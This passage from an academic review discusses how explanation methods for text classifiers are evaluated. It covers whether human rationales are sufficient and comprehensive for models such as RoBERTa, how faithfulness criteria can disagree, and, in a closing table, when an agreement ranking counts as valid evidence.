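Ranking explanation methods by plausibility assumes that the classifier relies on the words people marked, which is often not the case. Carton and colleagues tested logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa on six datasets. RoBERTa was the most accurate overall, but on five of the datasets the human marks were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only about 0.3 to 0.5. The assumption therefore isn't necessarily safer with a more accurate classifier.

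Individual examples show why the scores are hard to interpret. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked only one of two insults. Sufficiency was 1.0 and comprehensiveness 0.001, since either insult was enough for the classifier's prediction. In an e-SNLI pair, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying" in two sentences about a man on a couch. Sufficiency was 0.002 and comprehensiveness 0.999. The prediction depended on both the marked words and the rest of the text, perhaps because only the rest showed that both sentences described the same man.

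Some high scores mean nothing. For harmless Wikipedia comments, annotators had nothing to mark, and the classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. In one case, an empty rationale therefore had a sufficiency of 0.971. Carton and colleagues correct for this with

normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀),

where S is the sufficiency of the marks and S₀ that of an empty text. It has the same form as the correction for chance agreement, and it gives an empty rationale a score of zero. They also divide comprehensiveness by its value when every word is removed.

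On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa classified texts more accurately from the marked words alone than from the full text, in at least one of two set-ups (with and without training on the shortened texts). On MultiRC, the reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency was 0.85 and accuracy rose when RoBERTa was given only the marked sentences. So the marked text can contain good evidence for the label even when it doesn't reproduce the classifier's confidence.

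Carton and colleagues also removed marked words at random, a few at a time. For the reviews and the abusive comments, the remaining words stayed sufficient until many had been removed, which suggests that the marked words repeat the same evidence. For e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly because the marked words depend on each other. This affects how methods rank because occlusion scores poorly on repeated evidence, even when the classifier uses exactly the words people marked.

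They conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. Low scores don't show whether the annotator, the classifier or the shortened text is at fault. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so the check has to use the exact classifier whose explanations are being compared.

### Faithfulness scores can disagree too

Replacing agreement with a faithfulness score may not settle how methods rank, because the ranking can depend on which score is chosen. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (which measures how well word scores predict changes in the output) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

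The earlier review containing both "superb" and "delightful" illustrates this. The probability of "positive" is 0.95 for the full text, 0.94 without "superb" and 0.93 without "the". Suppose the probability is 0.94 for "superb" alone and 0.40 for "the" alone, and that one method selects "superb" while another selects "the". "Superb" scores much better on sufficiency because it preserves almost all of the probability, but "the" scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the probability by 0.02 instead of 0.01.

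Such differences also occur in practice. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, averaged results for five attribution methods over three French tasks. When they removed whole words, comprehensiveness was 1.51 times the random level for a French RoBERTa and 1.06 times for the multilingual XLM-R. When they instead altered each word in proportion to its score, it was 1.10 times the random level for both models. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), SHAP did best and LIME did no better than random in a pointing game, which checks whether a method's top-scoring features fall where the evidence should be. But when only a few top words were removed, accuracy fell slightly faster with LIME than with SHAP.

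Shanklin and colleagues argue that all explanations should be faithful but that faithfulness alone is not enough, and that an explanation's purpose should determine which comparisons a test makes. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Tests with planted tokens avoid some of this ambiguity, but only for classifiers and shortcuts like the ones tested.

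### When an agreement ranking is valid evidence

The table applies these results to common reasons for comparing explanation methods.

| Purpose | Is an agreement ranking valid evidence? | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method that best describes a classifier | Only if the classifier relies on the marked words | Tests that alter marked and unmarked words in this classifier, and planted tokens in the same type of network with the same method settings |
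| Finding shortcuts or bias | No, because the top-ranked method may be the one that hides the shortcut | Planted shortcuts similar to the suspected one, and test texts that reverse it |
| Checking whether a classifier uses sensible evidence | No, although one reliable method's agreement score can help | Separate evidence that the method is reliable, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human marks |
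| Judging whether training on rationales changed what a classifier uses | No | Altered marked and unmarked words, with label-only and random-mark networks for comparison |
| Choosing highlights that readers will find convincing | Yes, as a first filter | Readers' ratings, including ratings for wrong predictions, and no claim about the classifier's reasons |
| Helping users decide when to accept a prediction | No | Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, and users' accuracy with and without explanations |
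| Finding passages for annotators to read first | Yes | Marks from new annotators, and a measurement of the time saved |
| Reporting why a language model gave an answer | No | Tests that alter the cited words and measure the effect on the answer |
| Giving someone legally required reasons for a decision | No | A faithfulness test whose comparisons fit the purpose of the legal requirement |
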